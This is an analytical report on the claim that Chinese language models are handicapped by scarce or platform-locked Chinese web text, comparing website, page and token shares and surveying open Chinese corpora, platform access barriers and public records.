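# The claim that scarce, walled-off Chinese web data handicaps Chinese language models

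## What the claim says and how it spread

Since early 2023, journalists and policy researchers in China and abroad have argued that Chinese companies are at a disadvantage in building language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they cannot get enough good Chinese text to train them on. They usually cite a survey that found only about 1.3% of websites use Chinese. They also complain that much of what people in China now write goes into phone apps such as WeChat, a messaging and publishing service, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, where outside developers cannot easily collect it. This report calls the whole argument the handicap claim.

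### How a language model learns from text

To build a language model, developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text from web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. Software splits this text into tokens, the units a model processes. A token can be a word, part of a word, a single Chinese character or a common Chinese word of several characters.

The model is then trained to predict each token in the corpus from the tokens before it. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows as p falls. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average penalty. Grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning all help with prediction, so over trillions of tokens the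 model learns a good deal of each. Developers then train it further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, but most of its knowledge comes from the corpus.

A language model uses the same parameters for every language in its training data, so what it learns from an English chemistry page may help it answer a chemistry question in Chinese. How much carries over is an empirical question, and the handicap claim holds only if little does.

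Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free and regularly updated archive of web pages. A nonprofit builds it with a program that follows links across the public web and saves the pages it finds. Writers in the debate also often cite W3Techs (Web Technology Surveys), which reports which languages and software websites use. W3Techs gives each language's website share, the percentage of websites that use it, so a restaurant's single page counts for as much as a forum with a million threads. Common Crawl reports page share, the percentage of web pages whose main language is a given one. For Chinese, the page share has been roughly four times the website share.

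### Four premises and a conclusion

People who make the handicap claim seldom set it out in steps. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Chinese makes up a tiny part of the web.
2. Developers can therefore get only a little Chinese text for training.
3. The better Chinese text sits inside platforms that keep outsiders out.
4. A model's ability depends on how much good text it has read in its own language.

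The conclusion is that a shortage of text holds Chinese language models back.

A tiny share of the web does not necessarily mean a small supply of text, since a small percentage of an enormous web may still be more than a developer can use. The list also mixes up three complaints with different remedies: too little text requires digitising or writing more, closed text requires access, and poor text requires better filtering.

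The argument also has a gap, because the open Chinese web is as small for OpenAI or Google as it is for a company in Beijing, and a Chinese engineer can download the English part of Common Crawl as easily as anyone else. A shortage of Chinese text would hold back Chinese companies in particular only if they trained mostly on Chinese, or if English text did little for a model that serves Chinese users. The argument therefore depends heavily on how closely a model's ability is tied to text in its own language. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Keeping PRC AI Training Data Ideologically Pure*, a post on a blog of translations from Chinese, says that the proportion of training data in each language affects how well an AI performs. Few people would dispute that, but the conclusion requires a much stronger claim, that the proportion comes close to deciding how well the AI performs.

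### The articles of February 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within weeks every large Chinese technology company was working on a rival. In February 2023 Xiao Fang, a reporter for the Chinese business news outlet Jiemian, wrote a widely read article on why these companies would struggle. *China's ChatGPT Fever* (Zhang, 2023), an issue of the newsletter ChinaTalk, published long passages of it in English on 21 February.

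Xiao named two obstacles, thin training material and destructive competition among technology companies. As an example of the first, Xiao cited Plato, an earlier chatbot from the search company Baidu, which talked like an internet troll. People joked online that Baidu had trained it on the comment section of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Xiao argued that Baidu, ByteDance (the owner of Douyin) and their competitors judged content by how much time it killed and how much revenue it brought in, and did not bother to put books and literature online. Each platform had also closed its data to outsiders to keep its users, creating what Chinese writers call a data island (数据孤岛). Xiao complained that even sample contracts and documents were behind paywalls, and asked how a Chinese ChatGPT could then learn to help people write emails.

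The year before, a Peking University professor had told a media event that, as of 2021, English accounted for 60.4% of the world's top 10 million websites and Chinese for 1.4%, although the two languages had comparable numbers of internet users. Xiao cited these figures secondhand as confirmation of the low *quality* of Chinese content. But a count of websites by language doesn't measure how good their writing is, so Xiao was already treating evidence of scarcity as evidence of poor quality.

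ChinaTalk's founder, Jordan Schneider, inserted comments into the translation, and not all of them endorsed the article. After the passage on silos, he wrote "so much for China's 'data advantage'". In another comment, he was sceptical of Xiao, wondering how far the quality of discussion in a language would determine the quality of its models. He had a hunch that things would not work out that way.

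The same issue of the newsletter contains some support for the hunch. Residents of Hangzhou had just fallen for a fake government notice about lifting restrictions on car use, which ChatGPT had written in flawless official Chinese. Schneider found this especially remarkable because the human feedback used to train ChatGPT had been entirely in English. Zhang also reproduced a post by Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, who reported that the company's models had learned to follow instructions in other languages after almost exclusively English training, and added, "We still don't know why." This is evidence that skills can transfer between languages, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge can, because Leike was describing the later stage of training, and the underlying model had already been trained on plenty of Chinese text.

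The Financial Times published a report on the same theme on the day of the ChinaTalk issue. Language Log's *Vignettes of quality data impoverishment in the world of PRC AI*, a post on a linguistics blog, quotes both. The newspaper's analysts also used Plato as an example, saying the chatbot could not give the birthday of Jack Ma, the co-founder of the online retailer Alibaba. They blamed a lack of high-quality Chinese text on the internet and in other data sets. That explanation seems odd, because Ma is one of the most written-about people in China, and a small or badly trained model would get the date wrong however much Chinese text existed.

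The Financial Times reported that Baidu had trained Ernie, the model it was then preparing to release, mainly on Chinese text, with some English from Wikipedia and Reddit. The handicap claim requires Chinese companies to train their models mostly on Chinese text, as Baidu did, but this was a choice, and other developers could choose differently. Language Log suggested another explanation, that the Great Firewall (China's system for blocking foreign websites) keeps most of the web from Chinese developers. Baidu's use of Wikipedia and Reddit, both of which China blocks, counts against it. In March 2023, a reader of the blog also objected that engineers at the big technology companies could surely get past the firewall, and had simply not foreseen how useful the extra text would be. The same reader was more struck that ChatGPT outdid every earlier chatbot even though only a fraction of its training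 data was in languages other than English.

The "data advantage" that Schneider mocked was the conventional wisdom of the late 2010s. The investor Kai-Fu Lee did much to spread the idea that Chinese companies would have more data for AI than their American competitors, because China had more people online than any other country and they did more of their daily business by phone. The claim that scarce data handicaps Chinese language models only partly reverses this argument, because the two are about different kinds of data. Records of what people buy, watch and pay for are good for recommending products or scoring loans, but a language model needs prose. A country can have plenty of records and too little prose, and some Chinese writers have held both views. One is Chen Qiang, a management professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. Tongji SEM's *Chen Qiang* (2024), a summary of his article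 in the newspaper Guangming Daily, reports that China's many digital services generate vast amounts of data, while the collections of text and other material for training AI remain uneven in quality.

### Policy papers and the 2025 essay

Officials had begun to involve themselves in data supply even before the two articles came out. Zhang reports that Beijing's municipal government, in a policy paper of 13 February 2023, offered AI companies 15,880 public-sector data sets from 115 organisations. Over the next two years the handicap claim appeared regularly in Chinese policy journals, with varying figures. In *大规模精加工通用语料库建设的范例*, a March 2024 review of a book on Chinese corpora, 曲 (2024) put Chinese at under 1% of the high-quality text used to train models such as GPT-4, and English at over 90%. Those figures describe the training data of an American model, for which OpenAI had published no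 breakdown, and do not measure how much Chinese text a Chinese developer can find.

王 and 智 (2024), two researchers at CCID, an institute under China's industry ministry, made a much fuller version of the claim in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用*. They wrote that American developers released 109 foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2023, while Chinese developers released 20, and they attributed part of the gap to training data. They reported that Chinese accounted for 1.3% of text on the world's websites and 4.8% of Common Crawl. The website share had fallen from 4.3% in 2013, according to the W3Techs series they used. They attributed the fall to more than 900 million internet users moving to mobile platforms, which then cut their links with the ordinary web to protect their "data moats".

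The number of models a country releases is poor evidence for any of this, since money and chips affect it at least as much as text does. 王 and 智 concede that machine translation can make up for missing Chinese text where the content is objective knowledge. But they think it cannot supply Chinese values, and that a model trained mainly on English sources will lean towards Western ways of thinking. If they are right about translation, a model's ability depends much less on native-language text than the handicap claim requires, and the remaining concern is largely about its outlook. The paper's six recommendations include opening government data, digitising library holdings, persuading companies to connect their platforms, and treating AI training as fair use under copyright law.

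Others put the political worry first. Writing from the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, 李 (2024) argued in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* that the political leaning of a chatbot's answers depends mainly on its corpus, and called for a Chinese corpus with the correct political direction as a matter of national strategy. Li, Feng and Huang (2025), in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, found that Chinese corpora fell short in both quantity and quality and proposed a national platform to manage them. Authors who ask the state to pay for corpora have some reason to describe the shortage as severe, though they may be right.

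Outside China the claim merged with a separate concern, the disappearance of old Chinese websites. In The Star's *As China's Internet disappears, 'we lose parts of our collective memory'* (2024), the journalist Ian Johnson described this as a loss to history. A year later it had become an argument about AI in *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms*, an essay whose opening was reposted by the American political site Hot Air. The essay presents poor and missing data as a "technological ceiling" that authoritarian control has placed over Chinese AI. It reports that China had 3.9 million websites in 2023, down from 5.3 million in 2017, and that the Supreme People's Court released 3 million verdicts in 2023, down from 23 million in 2020. It also says that Tencent (the owner of WeChat) and ByteDance are reluctant to share their data.

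Those are real losses of Chinese text, and the court records in particular would make good training material. The essay's language figures are less helpful, because a single paragraph puts Chinese at 5.2% of Common Crawl, 1.1% of "all internet content" and 1.3% of global websites without explaining why the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. Table.Media's *AI* (2024), a short briefing from the consultancy Sinolytics, had given the same Common Crawl figures, 5.2% for Chinese and 43.2% for English, the previous September.

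### The return of the claim in 2026

In June 2026 the National Data Administration, the Chinese government's data agency, published a draft plan to expand the supply of training data by 2028. According to *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026), the plan covers images, audio and video as well as text, and includes data sets for particular industries, from farming and finance to self-driving cars. A month later Guangming Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, ran a full page of three articles calling for faster and better-coordinated work on Chinese-language data for AI. *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* (Chen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, gave a hopeful account of the campaign. Analysts in the article described language data as a "more winnable" field for China than chips, where American export controls hold it back, but they also saw problems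 of scarcity and quality.

Three weeks later, The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), dated 8 August, presented the same developments as a crisis. It made the handicap claim at full strength, saying that China was running out of high-quality Chinese text, that WeChat and Douyin shared nothing with outside developers, and that the shortage accounted for part of the gap between Chinese and American models. It also said that Chinese developers paid more per useful token than Western ones because their models had less native-language material to work with, but it gave no figure. Its account of Beijing's response relied on the June plan, which, as Jiang describes it, is mostly about industrial data and would do little to increase the supply of Chinese prose.

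The article also relies on a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that developers will run out of public text. Epoch expected technology companies worldwide to exhaust the supply between 2026 and 2032 (Fortune, 2024). Because every developer will meet this limit, it cannot by itself explain why some are behind.

The meaning of the 1.3% figure had meanwhile changed. In Xiao's article, the professor's 1.4% was a share of the top 10 million websites. The Next Web first describes the figure as a share of "global web content", which would be a measure of volume, and then writes in its last line that China itself "has 1.3% of the web".

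Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one of the experts in the August article, urged the authorities to digitise historical archives, ancient manuscripts, scientific literature and regional dialects. This proposal to make offline material available is narrower than the headline, and it would make sense whether or not Chinese models were behind. Some rights holders, meanwhile, are restricting the use of their work. Huaxia Publishing House put a notice in a new translation forbidding its use for AI training.

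Investors bet on the shortage. *算力之后是语料*, a 17 August article on the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, describes a jump in the shares of publishers and data suppliers, with one publisher, Dook, reaching its 20% daily limit.

By September the claim had reappeared in the scholarly press, this time without a number. 熊 and 刘 (2026), in *人工智能与语料库协同构建中国自主知识体系*, call Chinese text seriously insufficient and its share of public web corpora "not high". They warn of Westernised models and data islands, but their example of a data island is the records of workers in new kinds of jobs, whose employment registrations, platform ratings and complaints are scattered among labour offices, market regulators and platform companies. Combining those records might improve labour policy but would add very little to a pretraining corpus.

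## What the 1.3% figure counts, and how much Chinese text is available

The 1.3% figure is a real measurement, which W3Techs published again for August 2026. But it is a percentage of websites, while the first two premises of the handicap claim are about text. The Chinese share is higher when measured by pages instead of websites, and higher still when measured by tokens.

### How W3Techs counts

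W3Techs treats a site's language as a technology, like its web server or advertising network. According to its *Technologies Overview*, W3Techs does not count subdomains as separate sites, so all the blogs on wordpress.com subdomains count as one website. Baidu's search engine, encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and discussion forums also count as one website, because they are all on baidu.com or its subdomains.

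W3Techs leaves out duplicates, sites that redirect elsewhere and sites that show only a server's default page. The rest is the "relevant web", many millions of sites that the company judges to have some meaningful content or function. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, W3Techs also ignores parked domains, spam and other throw-away sites, and usually looks at a few sample pages of each site about once a month. It calculates each language's percentage among the sites whose language it knows (W3Techs, 2026).

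### A series that jumps

W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) shows Chinese's share of websites falling from 2.8% in January 2015 to 1.4% in January 2021 and 1.1% in January 2026. The monthly series, W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), shows it back up to 1.3% by August. The 2021 entries for English and Chinese match the figures in Xiao Fang's article.

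Other languages moved far more than Chinese did, and in ways that are hard to believe.

| Share of websites (%) | Jan 2015 | Jan 2018 | Jan 2022 | Jan 2025 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 51.2 | 63.6 | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| German | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Japanese | 5.0 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Italian | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Dutch | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
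| Turkish | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

It is very unlikely that most German, Japanese and Italian websites vanished between 2018 and 2022 and then came back, while Turkish ones did the reverse. A change in which sites W3Techs surveyed is a much more likely cause. The recovery began in 2022, when Amazon shut down the Alexa ranking of popular websites, which W3Techs had been using. But W3Techs says it used Alexa only for reports about top-ranked sites, and it marks no break in the language series, so the cause remains a guess.

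王 and 智 said that Chinese users moved to mobile apps and the Chinese share of the web collapsed. This series can't be used to date such a collapse or measure its size, because it also shows German falling from 5.6% to 2.0% and back. The decline in Chinese is probably at least partly real, though, since German, Japanese and Italian were back near their 2018 levels by 2025 and Chinese was not. The number of websites in China also fell over roughly the same years.

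The ranking is another reason for caution, because it puts Italian and Dutch ahead of Chinese even though Dutch has around 25 million native speakers and Chinese has more than a billion. This may well be right as a count of websites, since a Dutch plumber is likely to have a website and a Chinese plumber may only have a WeChat account. But the ranking is absurd as a measure of "web content", which is how news reports tend to describe it.

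### The objections of OBDILCI

*English@Web*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of language diversity on the internet, argues at length against W3Techs' language figures but praises the rest of W3Techs' work. Its main objection is to how W3Techs counts multilingual sites. OBDILCI infers that W3Techs assigns each site only one language, usually English if there is an English version, so the other versions are not counted.

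W3Techs' numbers support the inference. The company says its percentages can add up to more than 100 when sites use several technologies at once. But its language percentages for January 2026 add up to 99.9, which would be very unlikely if it counted a site with English, Chinese and Spanish versions three times.

Some of the other objections rest on a description of W3Techs' method that the company contradicts. According to OBDILCI, W3Techs surveys only the million most visited sites in a ranking called Tranco and checks the language of their home pages, where a few English buttons or an English error message can mislead the software. W3Techs says it surveys many millions of sites, uses Tranco only for its ranking reports, and looks beyond the home page in most cases.

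W3Techs may still misclassify some Chinese sites as English. Its *Distribution of content languages among websites that use China as server location* (2026) counts 32.8% of sites hosted in China as English. Some of these must belong to exporters who write for foreign customers. But even if all of them were in Chinese, the number of Chinese sites hosted in China would grow by only half, which would raise the 1.3% figure to about 2%.

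OBDILCI's last argument compares content with users. Chinese speakers made up 17.4% of internet users in 2024, so a 1.3% share of content gives a ratio of about 0.07. OBDILCI has found since 1998 that this ratio rarely falls outside 0.5 to 2, and it calls the W3Techs result "nonsense". But OBDILCI repeats the news reports' mistake of treating a share of websites as a share of content. It also assumes that people publish on the open web. If Chinese users write mainly inside apps, which is the third premise of the handicap claim, one should expect a ratio well below 0.5.

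At the other extreme, OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026), updated in April, uses a model rather than a count of pages to estimate that Chinese makes up 19.04% of all web pages, almost level with English at 20.08%. For the million most visited sites, it puts Chinese at only 2.77%, and OBDILCI attributes the gap to a European bias in the rankings.

Correcting for multilingual sites cannot account for the whole 19%. By OBDILCI's figures, 15 of every 100 websites are multilingual, with an average of five languages each, which makes 160 language versions per 100 sites. If W3Techs is right about the 1.3 sites it classes as Chinese, then even if all 15 multilingual sites also had a Chinese version, Chinese would make up only about 16 of the 160 versions, or 10%. The rest of the 19% would have to come from Chinese sites being unusually large, or from the model's assumptions about users.

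A third count, by the web-data company Dataprovider, disagrees with both. Its undated article *What languages does the web speak?* found that roughly 10% of websites were in Chinese, second only to English at 51%. Dataprovider's figures for English, German, Spanish and Japanese are fairly close to those of W3Techs, but its figure for Chinese is about eight times higher. This may be because the article is old, or because W3Techs filters out throw-away sites. The operators of Chinese gambling and pornography sites constantly put up new ones as the authorities block the old ones, and the filter would discard many of these. In that case the lower figure would be more useful to anybody looking for training text.

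### From websites to pages

A language's share of websites can differ from its share of pages or tokens. Suppose one of 100 websites is Chinese and has 5,000 pages, while the other 99 have 1,000 pages each. Chinese then has 1% of the websites but 4.8% of the pages (5,000 of 104,000). If each Chinese page also held twice as many tokens as each of the other pages, Chinese would have 9.2% of the tokens.

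The real share of Chinese pages is close to the one in the example. The two figures that recur in the debate, 4.8% and 5.2% of Common Crawl, both date from 2024, and two papers from 2026 report similar shares. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang et al., August 2026) reports that 5.19% of text records were Chinese and 45.14% were English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair et al., 2026) reports 5.6% of pages as Chinese and 42% as English.

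Common Crawl saved 2.19 billion pages in April 2026, so a 4.8% share is about 105 million pages. The newest crawl, from October, has 2.16 billion pages, of which 5.19% would be about 112 million. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one monthly crawl contains roughly a terabyte of Chinese text. They multiplied the crawl's total volume by the Chinese share of records, which assumes that Chinese pages are about as long as the rest.

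Page share is also an imperfect measure. Common Crawl (2024) runs a program called Compact Language Detector 2 on each page and reports the first language it returns, so a page that is half English and half Chinese is counted as only one of them. The program processes only HTML pages. According to Hugging Face's *The April 2026 web, by the numbers* (2026), these make up about 90% of the crawl, and the rest includes tens of millions of PDFs, the format of many academic papers and official reports.

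The crawler also obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to tell automated visitors to stay away, and it limits how often it visits any one site. Big, popular sites are therefore underrepresented. Common Crawl notes that the crawler asks servers for English, so a site with versions in several languages may send the English one. The organisation says its data has "always been biased towards English content".

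Most of this lowers the Chinese share, but spam raises it, since much of the Chinese text in the crawl advertises pornography. The 5% figure therefore reasonably describes what a developer finds in Common Crawl, but it is a poor guide to the Chinese web as a whole.

The share also varies a good deal with the kind of text. *Infini-News* (2026) describes a data set of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, covering August 2016 to April 2026, and identifies about 15.6 million of them, just over 1%, as Chinese. The data set is therefore a thin source of Chinese journalism, whatever the overall page share.

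### From pages to tokens

In 2023 there was good reason to think Chinese text was scarce. 颜, 高 and colleagues (2023), in *基座模型训练中的数据与模型架构*, a survey by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, roughly estimated how much a developer could collect. They listed 200 billion tokens from question-and-answer communities, 120 billion from novels, 100 billion from news, 90 billion from court judgments and 64 billion from blogs. Encyclopedias, patents, academic papers and classical poetry added about 25 billion more. The total was 598.8 billion, and they concluded that less than a trillion Chinese tokens were obtainable when training runs were already using more than a trillion.

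That estimate was soon out of date. Eight months later, *Chinese Tiny LLM* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2024) released MAP-CC, a corpus of about 800 billion Chinese tokens. In November 2025, *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection covering almost 200 languages, built from 7.2 petabytes of Common Crawl and Internet Archive data. Its simplified Chinese portion alone has 2.97 trillion tokens, about five times the 2023 total.

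Zhang and colleagues collected the sizes of the main open corpora. For corpora listed only in bytes, the token counts in brackets are estimates based on SkyPile's ratio of about four bytes per token.

| Corpus | Released | Chinese portion |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 2025 | 2.97 trillion tokens, 2.21 billion documents |
| MAP-CC | 2024 | about 800 billion tokens |
| CulturaX | 2024 | 227 billion tokens, 219 million documents |
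| CCI3-HQ | 2024 | about 500 gigabytes (120 billion tokens) |
| ChineseWebText | 2023 | 1.42 terabytes (340 billion tokens) |
| SkyPile-150B | 2023 | about 150 billion tokens, 233 million pages |
| WuDaoCorpora 2.0, public part | 2021 | 200 gigabytes (50 billion tokens) |

Adding these figures together would count many pages more than once, because most of the datasets draw on Common Crawl. The HPLT figure can also count the same Chinese page several times if crawlers saved it in different years. For most languages, Oepen and colleagues removed near-identical documents across the whole collection, but for Chinese, English and Russian they did so only within each crawl, to save computing time.

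It is unclear how large the discount should be. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) removed duplicates within each language across almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots, leaving 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages. Oepen and colleagues count 4.9 trillion non-English tokens in FineWeb2, against 13 trillion in HPLT 3.0, so FineWeb2's Chinese portion is probably much smaller than 2.97 trillion tokens. MAP-CC's 800 billion is a safer lower figure.

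HPLT treats Chinese and English alike in this respect, so it allows a fair comparison of the two. It has 16 trillion English tokens, a little over five for every Chinese one. The ratio of English to Chinese is about nine to one for pages in Common Crawl and 38 to one for websites in W3Techs' survey. Part of the difference between the page and token ratios comes from document length, since the Chinese documents in HPLT average about 1,340 tokens and the English ones about 900. Chinese text is scarcer than English text, but by a much smaller factor than the 1.3% figure suggests.

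Wilson and colleagues found a similar figure for data sets on Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. Chinese accounted for 1.0% of the volume, against 57% for English. This covers only data sets whose uploaders stated a language, and it excludes the Chinese text in multilingual collections such as CulturaX. It mostly reflects what people choose to upload to the platform.

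### Measured against a training run

Whether open Chinese corpora are large enough depends on what a developer wants to do with them. Meta trained Llama 3.1, its large open model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A company could not repeat that run entirely in Chinese with open corpora. HPLT's Chinese portion, at 3 trillion tokens including repeats, would cover a fifth of it, and MAP-CC, at 800 billion, about a twentieth.

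Training on the same text more than once helps to some extent. 颜 and colleagues cite experiments on a model with 9 billion parameters in which up to four passes over the data did almost no harm. Four passes over MAP-CC could supply about 3.2 trillion tokens of training, still far short of 15 trillion.

But developers have little reason to train on Chinese alone. Even Du and colleagues, who set out to build a model centred on Chinese, took a third of its 1.2 trillion training tokens from English text and code. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, four passes over MAP-CC would make Chinese a fifth of the mixture, four times its share of Common Crawl's pages. The second premise therefore holds only for a company that insists on training almost entirely in Chinese.

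Open corpora also give only a minimum for how much Chinese text is available, because they contain only what university groups, nonprofits and a few companies have been willing to collect and give away. Baidu has crawled the Chinese web for its search engine for more than two decades. A company with its own crawler can collect pages that Common Crawl never visits, and it can buy books and journals that no one could legally release for free.

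## Chinese text locked inside WeChat, Douyin and other platforms

The third premise of the handicap claim is that even a company with its own crawler cannot collect everything, because many Chinese platforms block outsiders from their content. This is largely true, but platforms restrict access in several ways, some of them easy to get around, and much of the restricted content would make poor training text.

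### How platforms keep outsiders out

The mildest method is an instruction in robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. On 8 August 2024 Baidu Baike, Baidu's encyclopedia of nearly 30 million entries, changed this file to bar Google's and Bing's crawlers, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu blocks Google, Bing from scraping content*. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that most large AI companies' crawlers obeyed such files but ByteDance's did not.

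A login wall is harder to pass because the server sends the full text only to people with an account. Zhihu, a question-and-answer site known for long, expert answers, put one up in 2020 and later relaxed it, according to BestHub's *Why Zhihu Forced Login and What It Means for Users*. The wall went up two years before ChatGPT appeared, so Zhihu's original reason is unlikely to have been to stop AI companies from copying its answers, a motive BestHub mentions as speculation.

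Content that exists only inside an app has no public page for a crawler to save. Rival platforms also block links to each other, which makes pages harder for people and crawlers to find. For years WeChat blocked links to Douyin and to Alibaba's shopping site Taobao, and Douyin's owner, ByteDance, sued WeChat's owner, Tencent, over the blocking in February 2021.

In July 2021 the industry ministry told 25 companies to review their own practices, including link blocking, according to Caixin's *Chinese Internet Firms Told to Tear Down Walls That Block Links* (2021). On 9 September it summoned Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and others and gave them until the 17th to stop blocking links to rivals, according to Yicai Global's *China Tells Internet Platforms to Stop Blocking Links to Rival Services*. WeChat began allowing these links on the deadline, but only in one-to-one chats, according to Caixin's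 *Tencent Opens WeChat to Rivals' Links as China App Walls Crumble* (2021). WeChat still blocks some links. In February 2026 it stopped users from opening promotional links from Alibaba's Qwen chatbot, after acting against Tencent's own chatbot, Yuanbao, the investor news site Futu reported.

The 2021 campaign, which writers on AI sometimes cite as an attempt to free up data, dealt with links, which let users open a page but don't give developers a copy of the text. A proposal from the following month would have mattered more. According to KrASIA's *WeChat and Douyin content may become searchable by external parties, report says*, the ministry was considering making both platforms' content available to outside search engines. Almost five years later, The Next Web still described both as closed.

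### Articles, chats and videos

The valuable part of WeChat's data is the public articles that newspapers, companies, government offices and individual writers publish through its Official Accounts. Anyone who has an article's address can read it in an ordinary browser. Before October 2021, however, people could find the articles only within WeChat or on Sogou, a smaller search engine that Tencent controlled, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent Blames WeChat Access for Search Engines on Loophole*. That month the articles began appearing on Google and Bing. Deng's *Tencent fixes WeChat bug* reported that Tencent blamed a fault in its instructions to crawlers and said it had fixed it. Much of the barrier was therefore a text file of instructions, which a less scrupulous developer could have ignored.

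Even a careful developer collecting this text would still have a legal problem. Lin (2025), in *Study on constraints and policy responses for production and circulation*, explains that Chinese copyright law requires permission before use, and that its 13 exceptions do not clearly cover AI training. Getting permission for every WeChat article would be prohibitively expensive. Lin also describes a dispute between Metaso, an AI search company, and CNKI, China's main database of academic journals. CNKI accused Metaso of infringement after it listed CNKI's papers. Metaso argued that it used only titles and abstracts, but it dropped the material after the accusation.

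The other part, private chats, probably contains far more words than the articles, but it hardly belongs in the argument, because training on chats would raise obvious consent problems and would not help much. *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, Alibaba's research institute, 2024) says that language models do not depend on personal information and that too much of it makes them worse. It also gives unfiltered social media conversation as an example of text that damages a model.

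Douyin is mostly video, so a developer must run speech recognition on it to get text. Transcripts of lectures or repair tutorials could be useful, as could recordings of dialects that people seldom write down. But speech recognition makes mistakes, and the copyright problem is the same as for articles. The footage is more useful for training video generators.

Some of the better-known walled-off platforms have also been less closed to Chinese developers than the debate implies. Fu and colleagues say that the Chinese text for Alibaba's Qwen models came mainly from Zhihu, Baidu Baike and the question-and-answer service Baidu Zhidao, none of which Alibaba owns. Baidu Baike later changed its robots.txt file to shut out the American search engines Google and Bing.

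### Western platforms close too

In July 2024 the American forum Reddit blocked every major search engine except Google, which pays for the right to train on Reddit's posts. Facebook has long kept most of its posts behind a login. Western news publishers gained an easy way to refuse AI crawlers in August 2023, when OpenAI released instructions for blocking its own, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers?*

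*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tracks web pages from state-funded media, including public broadcasters such as the BBC. Of these, the number of pages from editorially independent outlets in English crawls fell several-fold from 2024, which the paper attributes to publishers opting out. Pages from government-controlled outlets fell much less, so their share of state-funded media pages rose from about 60% to 93% by mid-2025. State-funded media make up only about 0.2% of English pages, so the damage to a whole corpus is small, but Chinese writers complain about the same process.

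China's case differs from the West's in degree. A Western newspaper, company or town council normally has a website, even if it also posts on Facebook, while many Chinese organisations publish mainly on WeChat. Reddit's deal with Google also gives at least one outside developer lawful access to Reddit's text. Tencent and ByteDance have more reason to keep their text to themselves, because they build their own language models.

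### Closed public records

Court judgments, patents and official reports are well written and usually accurate, and the state could release them without asking any platform. But it has been publishing fewer court judgments. Fu and colleagues give the same figures as the 2025 essay, a fall from over 23 million in 2020 to 3 million in 2023. They add that a new national database, due to open in January 2024, would be available only to court staff on an internal network. By contrast, American courts publish almost all their judgments and let software download them in bulk.

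Court judgments made up about 15% of the Chinese tokens that a developer could collect, according to the 2023 survey from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan. Losing access to them probably has a modest effect on a general chatbot, because existing corpora contain copies of older judgments and judgments are repetitive. The effect would be much larger for a company building a legal assistant.

Besides secrecy, several obstacles make public records hard to use as training data. For *人工智能公共语料库建设、共享与开放*, 王, 何 and 郑 (2026) held 14 group discussions with officials and companies in an eastern provincial capital, and took part in the city's corpus project from March to August 2025. Some officials did not realise that everyday documents could train a model. Those who did had little incentive to clean and label them, lacked the tools, and feared blame if something sensitive leaked. One company compared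 the unclear rules to a sword hanging over its head. Another said that a licence for public data took three to six months if things went quickly, and sometimes most of a year.

Lin describes similar problems nationally. Each local government sets its own terms and prices for public data, which Lin compares to a motorway with separately run toll booths. Lin also blames companies and investors, saying that some platforms prefer low-risk projects and rush their models into games, social media and advertising, while investors push start-ups to earn money quickly instead of building up data. Lin proposes stricter rules for what models produce and looser rules for the data that goes into them, with a copyright exception for training and a single national platform for public data.

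Li and colleagues had proposed a similar platform a month earlier, with a central catalogue and regional centres that would hold the data. The state's main response so far is the National Data Administration's draft plan for data sets by 2028. The plan emphasises industrial data, so it may help a hospital or a carmaker, but it would not open up the text inside WeChat.

### Propaganda and spam on the open web

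A related complaint is that the Chinese text outside these platforms is mostly propaganda and junk. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the propaganda in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus built from web crawls. They gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Communist Party's Publicity Department, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. According to the project's web page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, software broke each of 189.5 million documents into five-word sequences and compared them with those in the official articles. A similarity score of at least 0.2, where 1 means identical, counted as a match.

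About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most were full or partial copies elsewhere. This explains why Li, Haider and colleagues, who looked only at state outlets' own sites, found that those sites supplied just 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb2.

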